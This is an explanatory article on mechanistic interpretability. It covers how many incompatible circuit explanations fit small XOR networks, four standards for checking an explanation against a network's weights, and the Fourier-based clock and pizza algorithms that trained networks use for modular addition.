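# Checking Mechanistic Explanations Against a Neural Network's Weights

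## Why one network can have many explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers propose mechanistic explanations of particular things a network does. Each explanation consists of an algorithm and a statement of which parts of the network carry out its steps. Researchers often compare this work to reverse engineering a compiled program to recover its source code from the machine code.

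Finding an explanation that fits has turned out to be easier than showing that no other explanation fits equally well. Several contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in the same network can pass every test in common use, which researchers call non-identifiability. Some researchers therefore want an explanation to also agree with the network's weights, the numbers set during training that define what the network computes on every possible input. This requirement can be defined in at least four ways, and how far it narrows the candidates depends a good deal on the definition.

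### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of small units, the neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that come out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with one constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most common choice (the "ReLU") replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one alone. For a neuron with two inputs the whole computation is

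a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here w₁, w₂ and b all count as weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The result a is an activation. The network computes it anew each time it runs, and its value depends on the input.

Without the nonlinear step, extra layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The standard example is XOR, the logic function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No single weighted sum with a cut-off computes XOR, but a network with a layer in between can. For instance, one neuron can compute "A or B", another can compute "A and B", and the output neuron can subtract the second from the first. The nonlinear step also makes weights harder to interpret, because the effect of any one weight depends on whether the neuron's total is above zero for a given input.

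Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which alternates layers like these (called MLP layers, for "multilayer perceptron") with attention layers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every word or word fragment in the text, and attention heads move information between these vectors. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into fractions that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in those proportions. The matrices that produce the scores and pick out what to copy are weights. The fractions are activations, which change from sentence to sentence.

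### Outputs, activations, weights

The simplest way to test an explanation is to run the proposed algorithm and the network on the same inputs and count how often their outputs agree. Agreement reveals very little about mechanism, because two systems can compute the same function by different means. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case by pairing a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a one-way chain that has exactly the same input-output probabilities at the moment when the experimenter reads the answer. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that moment can tell the two apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

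Most tests work by interfering with activations. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component, or replaces its value with a stand-in, and watches the output. If the behaviour collapses, the component was necessary. If the behaviour survives when the researcher removes everything outside a chosen set of components and connections, that set is sufficient, and researchers call it a circuit for the behaviour. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

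The measured effect of a neuron can depend heavily on the value used to replace its own. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters about capital cities and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's margin in favour of the right answer fell by 27%. Giving the neurons their values from other capital questions instead had almost no effect, because those values are nearly the same on every question. The neurons affect the answer, but there is no sign that they hold information specific to one capital, such as Paris.

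An interchange intervention is a stricter test because it checks the algorithm's intermediate steps. Suppose the explanation is that an XOR network computes "(A or B) and not (A and B)", with the value of "A and B" stored in one particular neuron. To test this, we run the network on (0,1), where "A and B" is 0, and record the neuron's activation. Then we run the network on (1,1), where "A and B" is 1 and the algorithm outputs 0, but we replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value and let the rest of the computation proceed. In the algorithm, changing "A and B" to 0 while keeping "A or B" at 1 changes the output to 1. If the network's output also changes to 1, the explanation passes on this pair of inputs. Two binary inputs give 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of them on which the network and the algorithm agree. The best possible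 result is a score of 1 for every intermediate variable.

To test an explanation against the weights, a researcher inspects and multiplies the weight matrices and checks whether they would produce the steps it describes.

### Listing every explanation of an XOR network

For most networks, nobody knows how many explanations can get a perfect score on activations, because nobody can list the candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list them. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and they trained it until it computed XOR perfectly. They then searched it for explanations in both of the directions that researchers use on larger models.

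One search ran every subnetwork on its own, with the rest of the network removed. The 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR without error counted as perfect circuits. The search then went through each circuit layer by layer and, for each neuron, recorded every logic gate whose values fitted its activations. This gave an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Another XOR network of the same shape, in the paper's appendix, shows more clearly where such numbers come from. In one of its circuits, a first-layer neuron's activation has three levels, depending on how many of the inputs are 1, and the cutoff between "off" and "on" can go on either side of the middle level. The neuron works as a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) if the cutoff is −0.003, and as a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0) if it is 0.321. Each choice changes which gates fit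 later in the circuit, and this circuit of five neurons has 24 interpretations.

The other search started from algorithms, in this case candidate formulas for XOR. Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values and scored each mapping by interchange intervention accuracy. They kept only mappings that scored 1 and were minimal, a condition meant to avoid counting near-copies of one mapping separately. On the first network they tried only two formulas and found 159 such mappings, including some for each formula. Together, the two searches found 45,702 explanations of this tiny network.

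Two explanations can both be true if they concern different behaviours or describe the same one at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only when both address the same behaviour and simplify the network by the same strategy, yet posit different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible in this sense, though some of the conflicts are less substantial than the count suggests. In the appendix network, four of 56 XOR formulas pass, and two of the four are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Those are one formula in two notations, on the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped. The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss, because either of two first-layer neurons can play the part of "A or B" with a perfect score.

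Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on simple logic gates, again with two hidden layers, and varied the width of those layers from two neurons to five. As the layers widened, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because that search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

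Poor training and excess network capacity account for only part of the surplus of explanations. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms but did not change the number of mappings per algorithm. Training one network on several gates at once reduced both counts, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, while the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

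The natural way to choose among explanations is to take the simplest, which here means the sparsest circuit. In these experiments, that did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt the principle, since following it could mean rejecting an entirely different account of the network because it uses one more node.

Researchers have also found many circuits in networks larger than these toy ones. Méloux and colleagues studied a network with 128-neuron layers that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not enumerate circuits for the whole network, but its last few small layers alone had 3,209 valid ones, so the full network has at least that many if it has any. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues found the same kind of multiplicity in five Pythia language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated searches on the same kind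 of input gave different circuits, which in the largest model shared only 38.5% of their combined connections. They argue, however, that these circuits all carry out one computation.

Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network doesn't need a unique explanation and can use any that works. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

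### Four ways to agree with the weights

All the tests that these explanations passed use only activations on chosen inputs. A neuron counts as a NAND gate if its activations on the validation data split in the right way, even if nobody has derived the gate from the neuron's incoming weights. This may not matter much when there are four possible inputs, but a language model can receive vastly more inputs than anyone will ever run.

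More algorithms fit the same network when the map from its activations to an algorithm's variables is allowed to be more complex. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if this map can be arbitrarily complex. Most studies avoid the problem by using only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly.

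The idea of examining the weights instead predates this argument. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that detect curves at a particular angle. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one. When both prefer the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. An earlier detector inhibits a later one that prefers the opposite angle. "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights," they wrote. They also used their understanding of a curve detector to set all its weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller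 weights.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a neural network to a compiled program. It treats the weights as the program's instructions, and so as "the fundamental thing you want to understand".

What counts as agreement has varied since then. From the least demanding version to the most:

1. One weight matrix shows the pattern that the explanation predicts, as the curve-shaped grid does. This rules out explanations that predict a different pattern in that matrix.
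2. Every step of the explanation follows from the weights. This rules out any explanation with a step that the network's own numbers do not carry out, even if the activations on the tested inputs happen to fit it.
3. Weights that a researcher sets from the explanation alone reproduce the network. This rules out explanations that are too vague to build from, or that omit something the behaviour needs.
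4. A proof that starts from the weights, and uses the explanation to stay short, guarantees a minimum accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved such bounds for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. This rules out explanations that fit the inputs somebody tried and go wrong elsewhere, since they support only a weak guarantee.

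The ranking is rough. A hand-built copy shows that an explanation is enough to produce the behaviour, but the trained network may still work differently, because different weights can compute the same function. Fixed weights can also fit more than one explanation, as with the neuron that can be read as either a NAND or a NOR gate.

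## Reading a trigonometric algorithm from the weights of a small network

Networks trained on modular addition have become a standard test case for reading a whole algorithm from trained weights. In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 = 37, and worked out the algorithm it uses.

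The network takes a, b and an equals sign as input and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, or logit. Its output is the answer with the highest score. An embedding matrix turns each number into a vector of 128 values, which pass through four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. The network was trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

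### Waves in the embedding matrix

Each row of the embedding matrix holds 113 weights, one for each number from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues looked for a pattern in these rows using the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves.

For a list of 113 entries, the waves are cos(2πkn/113) and sin(2πkn/113), where n is the position in the list and k is the frequency, the number of full cycles the wave completes over the list. Only frequencies 1 to 56 are needed, because at whole-number positions a wave of frequency 113 − k has the same values as one of frequency k, apart from a sign. The 56 cosines, 56 sines and a constant make 113 components, exactly enough to rebuild any list of 113 numbers.

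You can measure how much of a wave a list of numbers contains by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, the list 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 has the same values as the cosine of frequency 2, which completes two cycles over eight entries, so the products add up to 4. The cosine of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, and its products with the list add up to 1 − 1 = 0. The list contains only frequency 2, whereas a list of random numbers would contain some of every frequency.

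Nanda and colleagues did this for all 128 rows and combined the results for each frequency. Only six of the 56 frequencies had more than a negligible size. The network's key frequencies are the five of these that its later parts used significantly: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency give the coordinates of a point on a circle. At frequency 14, the number n sits 14n/113 of a full turn around the circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the wrap-around at 113 needs no separate step because adding 113 makes exactly 14 full turns.

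### From neurons to scores

At the output end of the network, two matrices turn neuron activations into a score for each possible answer. Their product, the neuron-logit map, gives the direct effect of each of the 512 neurons on each of the 113 scores. The map leaves out a path that carries information around the MLP layer. Removing that path raised the network's loss (the penalty for putting probability on wrong answers) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ but did not change its accuracy, so Nanda and colleagues ignored it.

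They applied the Fourier transform to this matrix too, this time along the 113 answers. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the matrix almost perfectly, and what they miss has less than 0.55% of its size. With wₖ short for 2πk/113, the score of an answer c is therefore approximately

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ [ cos(wₖc) · Uₖ + sin(wₖc) · Vₖ ]

Uₖ and Vₖ are weighted sums of the neuron activations, with weights taken from the matrix. So whatever the activations are, the scores can only be a weighted sum of these ten waves.

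Suppose that Uₖ is proportional to cos(wₖ(a+b)), and Vₖ to sin(wₖ(a+b)). The identity cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y then turns each bracket into a single cosine:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

The positive number αₖ is the strength of wave k. A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

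The embedding matrix supplies waves in a and waves in b, but the formula needs waves in a+b. Two more identities connect them:

cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

Both require multiplying a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*. A matrix can only take weighted sums of its inputs, so the multiplication has to happen in the attention heads or the neurons' nonlinear step.

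### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, but only by about 0.0015. The 113 scores are cosines of 113 equally spaced angles, so the margin over the runner-up is always 1 − cos(2π/113). A different frequency only changes which wrong answers come second. At frequency 14, they are the answers that are off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113.

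Several frequencies help because the wrong answer with the highest value differs from one frequency to another. The table gives the value of each wave for the correct answer and for two wrong ones.

| Frequency | Correct answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
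| Sum | 5 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

Frequencies 14 and 35 together eliminate the answer that is off by 8. The new runner-up is off by 16, and the margin is 0.045. With all five frequencies that answer still comes second, but the margin is now 2.41, more than 1,500 times what one frequency gives. (This assumes that all five waves are equally strong, which is a simplification.)

A network could also widen a small margin by scaling up its scores. To reach a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with one wave, it would have to multiply that wave by about 10,000, compared with a factor of about 7 for five waves. Training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so the solution with several frequencies incurs a much smaller penalty.

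### Which steps come from the weights

Nanda and colleagues gathered evidence by analysing weight matrices directly, fitting formulas to activations, and deleting or replacing part of the computation. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Step | Read from the weights | Fitted to activations | Deleted or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding turns numbers into waves | 6 of 56 frequencies are more than negligible | – | – |
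| Attention weighs a against b | One wave explains 92–99% of the variance in each head's scores | One wave explains 98–99% of the variance in each head's attention fractions | A straight line in place of the softmax lowers loss to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP produces waves in a+b | Nothing | Products of waves at one frequency explain over 85% of the variance in 433 of 512 neurons; waves in a+b explain 93–98% of the variance in Uₖ and Vₖ | Fitted formulas in place of the 433 neurons raise loss by 3%; keeping only the waves in a+b lowers it to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
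| Output turns waves into scores | Ten waves reproduce the neuron-logit map, with under 0.55% left over | The logit formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores | Keeping only the ten directions halves loss; removing them raises it to 5.27 |

The last figure is worse than the loss of 4.7 from guessing at random. Deleting any one key frequency from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Several simplifications improve the network, which is good evidence for the formula because it suggests that what the formula leaves out is mostly noise.

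The attention heads do part of the multiplication, and this part can be read fairly fully from the weights. The equals sign is the same in every sum, so multiplying a head's matrices together gives one fixed attention score for each number from 0 to 112, and these scores follow a wave. Heads 0 and 2 multiply a wave in their attention fractions by waves of the same frequency in what they copy, which gives the products for frequencies 35 and 52. Heads 1 and 3 have opposite attention patterns and copy the same thing, so their products cancel and together they pass on only a scaled-up version of the embedding. Most of the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP layer.

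The original study did not derive this step from the network's weights. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that the study describes what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out without explaining how the layer turns one into the other. The fits over all 12,769 sums do show that the right waves come out, but they rely on running the network on every input, the kind of evidence that reading the weights was supposed to replace.

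Neurons could do this because applying a nonlinearity to a sum of two waves produces an output that contains products of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a layer of ReLU neurons with cosine weights and suitably matched phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron in a trained two-layer network makes a biased contribution to the answer, and that the biases cancel out over many neurons. Neither result establishes that the 512 neurons in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues work this way.

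Yip and colleagues derived the MLP layer's step for a related set of networks, whose attention they fixed in advance and which use a variant called the pizza algorithm. In their weights, each neuron's output wave has twice the phase of its input wave, and the phases spread fairly evenly around the circle. Summing the neurons' outputs therefore approximates an integral whose known value is a cosine of a+b−c. The weights alone guarantee that the error is at most 48–70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the measured error is 3–5%. Most of the network's precision therefore remains unproved, even with this explanation of the MLP layer.

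The explanation of the original transformer clearly meets the least demanding standard for agreement with the weights, since two matrices show the predicted pattern and the attention scores come close to it. It does not meet the next standard, which requires every step to follow from the weights.

### The same waves in a recurrent network

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 256 units on addition modulo 113 and repeated much of the analysis. This network reads a, b and the equals sign in sequence and updates an internal state each time. The embedding and output matrices both concentrate on the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54), although nothing in the training forced them to match. Each matrix needs only 12 components for perfect accuracy, and in the output matrix these form six pairs, each dominated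 by one frequency.

Removing any single frequency from the output matrix left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three reduced it to 87.3%, four to 28.3%, and all six to chance. This is roughly what one would expect, since each extra frequency widens the correct answer's existing margin over the other answers.

Rangamani fitted waves in a+b to the network's final state, with relative errors of 0.003 to 0.017, but likewise did not derive them from the weights that update the state. The matrix that carries the state from one item to the next needs 32 components, which do not correspond to single frequencies.

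Theory gives some reasons to expect waves in networks like these. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, prove that in a simplified network with one hidden layer, the weights of a given size that separate right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin are cosines, with a single frequency per neuron. Their solution uses every possible frequency. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that weight decay favours a single circle. The transformer has five key frequencies and the recurrent network has six, so the theory so far explains the shape of the weights better than the number of frequencies.

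### Do language models add this way?

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use a version of the same algorithm to add numbers up to 99. In this account, the models place each number on a helix, which combines circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line, and rotate the helices for a and b to get the one for a+b.

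The evidence for this claim comes from activations. The researchers fitted the helix to the first layer's output vectors rather than to the embedding matrix, because earlier work had found that the first layer matters for arithmetic. They then replaced the real values in the models with the fitted ones, which restored the right answer almost as well as the real values did. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, they fitted similar formulas to the inputs of important neurons and kept about 75% of the performance. They could not find how the neurons compute the helix for a+b from the helices for a and b, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not either.

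Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closer to reading the weights. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same three models. They used interchange interventions to find which directions in its activations hold the result of a sum, then searched one MLP layer for neurons whose output weights point in those directions. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The output weights also fall into groups, each matching circles of one period. But they found both the directions and the circles from activations, and used the weights to confirm that explanation.

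Finding waves in a language model's embedding matrix would not settle the question either. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. The same peaks appear in an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A simple classifier could read a number's last digit from the embeddings of a transformer they trained. It did no better than chance on the LSTM's embeddings, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. The researchers prove that this kind of structure requires a peak but that a peak does not guarantee it, and they list the study by Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred too much from such peaks.

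I think the criticism is a good one for anyone who stops at the embedding matrix.

This objection is weaker for the small transformer, because its embedding matrix contains little besides the waves, and the neuron-logit map and ablations show that the network uses them.

### What small trained networks can show

With a small network, researchers can check an explanation on every possible input, compare it with the known mathematics of the task, and follow the mechanism through training. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss of earlier versions of their transformer using only the key frequencies. This loss began to fall while the ordinary loss on unseen sums was still flat, so the algorithm was forming well before the sudden jump in accuracy known as grokking. This technique requires knowing the finished mechanism first, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have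 demonstrated it most completely on grokking.

How readable the weights are depends on how the network was trained, even for the same task and network size. Nanda and colleagues also trained transformers with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. These networks got at least 99.6% of sums right, but their embedding matrices did not concentrate on a few frequencies. They scored 0.19–0.26 on a sparsity scale from 0 to 1, while one-layer networks trained with weight decay on different amounts of data scored 0.62–0.80.

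A small network's algorithm can also be a poor guide to what a larger one does. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for this addition as for any other sum. Rotating around a circle, as the small transformer would, had been a natural guess because language models represent the months as points on a circle.

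## Clock or pizza in modular addition

Finding waves in the embedding matrix and the neuron-logit map is not enough to determine how a network adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks much like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, and some of these networks appeared to use a different algorithm on the same waves. They called the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found the clock, because it adds angles as a clock face does, and the new one the pizza. Later researchers have disagreed about whether these are two algorithms or one.

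### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms start from the circles in the embedding matrix. The number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is the frequency. On a clock face, where p is 12 and k is 1, each number sits 30 degrees after the one before it.

From there the clock algorithm has two steps:

1. Multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, using the identities from the previous section, to get the point (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).
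2. Compare this point with the position of each possible answer c. The score of c is cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 8 + 6, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees. They add up to 420, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

The pizza algorithm has three steps:

1. Average the two points. The midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
2. Double the midpoint's angle and drop the sign of the factor in front, which gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).
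3. Compare with the position of each answer c. The score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 8 + 6, the midpoint lies at 210 degrees, and doubling gives 420 degrees again. 1 + 1 also equals 2, but its midpoint lies opposite, at 30 degrees, so doubling gives 60 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

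The pizza algorithm doesn't need the clock algorithm's multiplication. A matrix can average two points, and absolute values are enough to approximately double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The pizza algorithm fails when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums mod 12 are 8, 10 and 0. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is then zero, so every answer gets the same score. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still get weak scores. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

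The clock and pizza algorithms differ only in the attention and MLP layers between the embedding matrix and the neuron-logit map. Both need the same circles in the embedding matrix, and both end by comparing a point with the same waves in c, so neither matrix can show which algorithm a network uses. These two matrices gave the clearest weight-based evidence for Nanda and colleagues' explanation.

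### Comparing networks by their scores and gradients

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible sums. They compared two in detail. Model B has ordinary attention. Model A has constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input is, so its attention heads can add the embeddings but cannot multiply them. A setting called the attention rate blends the two, with 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. (Yip and colleagues describe this scale the other way round in one passage.)

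They designed two measures to tell a pizza from a clock.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The gradient for each input is the direction in which a small change to its embedding raises the score fastest. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, changing either has the same effect, so the measure is 100%. In the clock formula, the two gradients differ by the angle w(a−b), so the average over all pairs of inputs is zero.

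Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on the difference a−b. It is the standard deviation of that score over the 59 pairs with a given difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a−b almost completely determines the score, as the extra factor in the pizza formula predicts.

| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
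|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues call Model A a pizza and Model B a clock. They typically find a distance irrelevance below 0.4 in pizzas and above 0.4 in clocks. They use a high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock, but treat distance irrelevance as the decisive measure for a pizza. This is sensible because Model A's gradient symmetricity of 99.37% follows almost entirely from its architecture. Constant attention only adds embeddings, so the figure would be just as high if the MLP layer did something else. Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33.36% is also well above the zero of a pure clock.

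Both measures are computed from the network's scores and how much those scores shift under small changes, so anyone can calculate them without looking at the weights.

Another test edits the embedding matrix to leave only one circle. Model A then gets 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy drops to zero at particular values of a−b, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Model B's accuracy does not depend on a−b. With one circle left, the pizza formula explains 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

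Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks with attention rates between 0 and 1. Pizzas dominated at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved towards higher rates as the networks got wider. Architecture does not fully determine which algorithm a network learns. After several attempts at training networks 1,024 units wide with ordinary attention, they found one that was a pizza by both measures, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

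The clock and pizza explanations also don't cover most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Embeddings closely followed circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

### How the MLP layer doubles an angle

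Zhong and colleagues did find the pizza algorithm in the weights of one network, which had no attention and two hidden layers. Removing the nonlinear step in the second hidden layer left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so the network did not need it. After they aligned the weight matrices with the circles, almost every neuron contributed to only one circle. They wrote out the weights of the first circle's 44 neurons, added up the neurons' contributions at points all the way around the circle, and got a curve very close to 8 cos(2t+2). The weights therefore double the angle, with a change of scale and starting point. But the 44 sets of weights look random, and the calculation does not explain why the neurons' contributions add up to a cosine.

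The reason lies in the doubled phases that Yip and colleagues found in networks with constant attention. Leaving aside a factor that all neurons of one frequency share, neuron number i receives a wave cos(w(a+b)/2 + φᵢ) and adds a wave cos(wc + 2φᵢ) to the scores. The sum over the neurons approximates this integral over all phases from −π to π:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

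Substituting x = w(a+b)/2 + φ shows why the doubling matters. The output wave becomes cos(2x − w(a+b−c)), so a, b and c now enter only through a+b−c, and the remaining integral over x has a fixed value. If the output phase equalled the input phase, the half-angle w(a+b)/2 would remain and the scores would peak at the wrong answers.

Each neuron is in effect one rectangle under the curve, with a width that depends on the size of its weights. Yip and colleagues used this to bound the error from the weights alone. The curve never rises or falls faster than 2 units per radian, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding up the worst cases takes one pass over the neurons, with no need to run the network on every pair of inputs. (Gross and colleagues had proposed short proofs of this kind as a measure of understanding.) In the network they studied most closely,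 the result for each key frequency was:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error measured on all inputs | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Error bound proved from the weights | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

Any bound below 100% shows that the integral describes something real in the weights. These bounds are loose mainly because they add up the sizes of all the errors, while in practice a rectangle that is too high is often near one that is too low, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to account for this cancellation.

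The neurons' phases are less evenly spaced than a reader might expect from the word "integral". For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps between points placed at random on a circle also have a standard deviation about equal to their average, so the phases look more like random draws than an even grid.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained from 151 random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. Among those 100 networks, the output phase closely matched twice the input phase at every key frequency in 78, and 54 passed a test for evenly spread phases. So at most 54 of the 151 networks pass every check. The spacing test is probably too strict, though, because the measured errors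 of the integral were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks. The explanation fits most networks of this kind, but not all.

### Pizza neurons with clock-like scores

Yip and colleagues then fitted both formulas to the scores of their main network, whose attention layer cannot multiply and whose neurons double angles as the pizza requires. The clock formula fitted better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula, so someone judging by the scores alone would mistake the network for a clock.

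The discrepancy comes from the linear part of the ReLU, which is the x/2 in max(0, x) = |x|/2 + x/2. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the absolute-value part, the pizza formula fitted with an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula with 0.85. Most neurons also respond weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency, and through the linear part these responses add a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). This term is strongest where the pizza is weakest, since −cos(w(a−b)) equals 1 when a and b are opposite each other on the circle.

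The table gives the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) for four positions of a and b, assuming the correction is half as strong as the main term.

| Angle between a and b | Pizza factor | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

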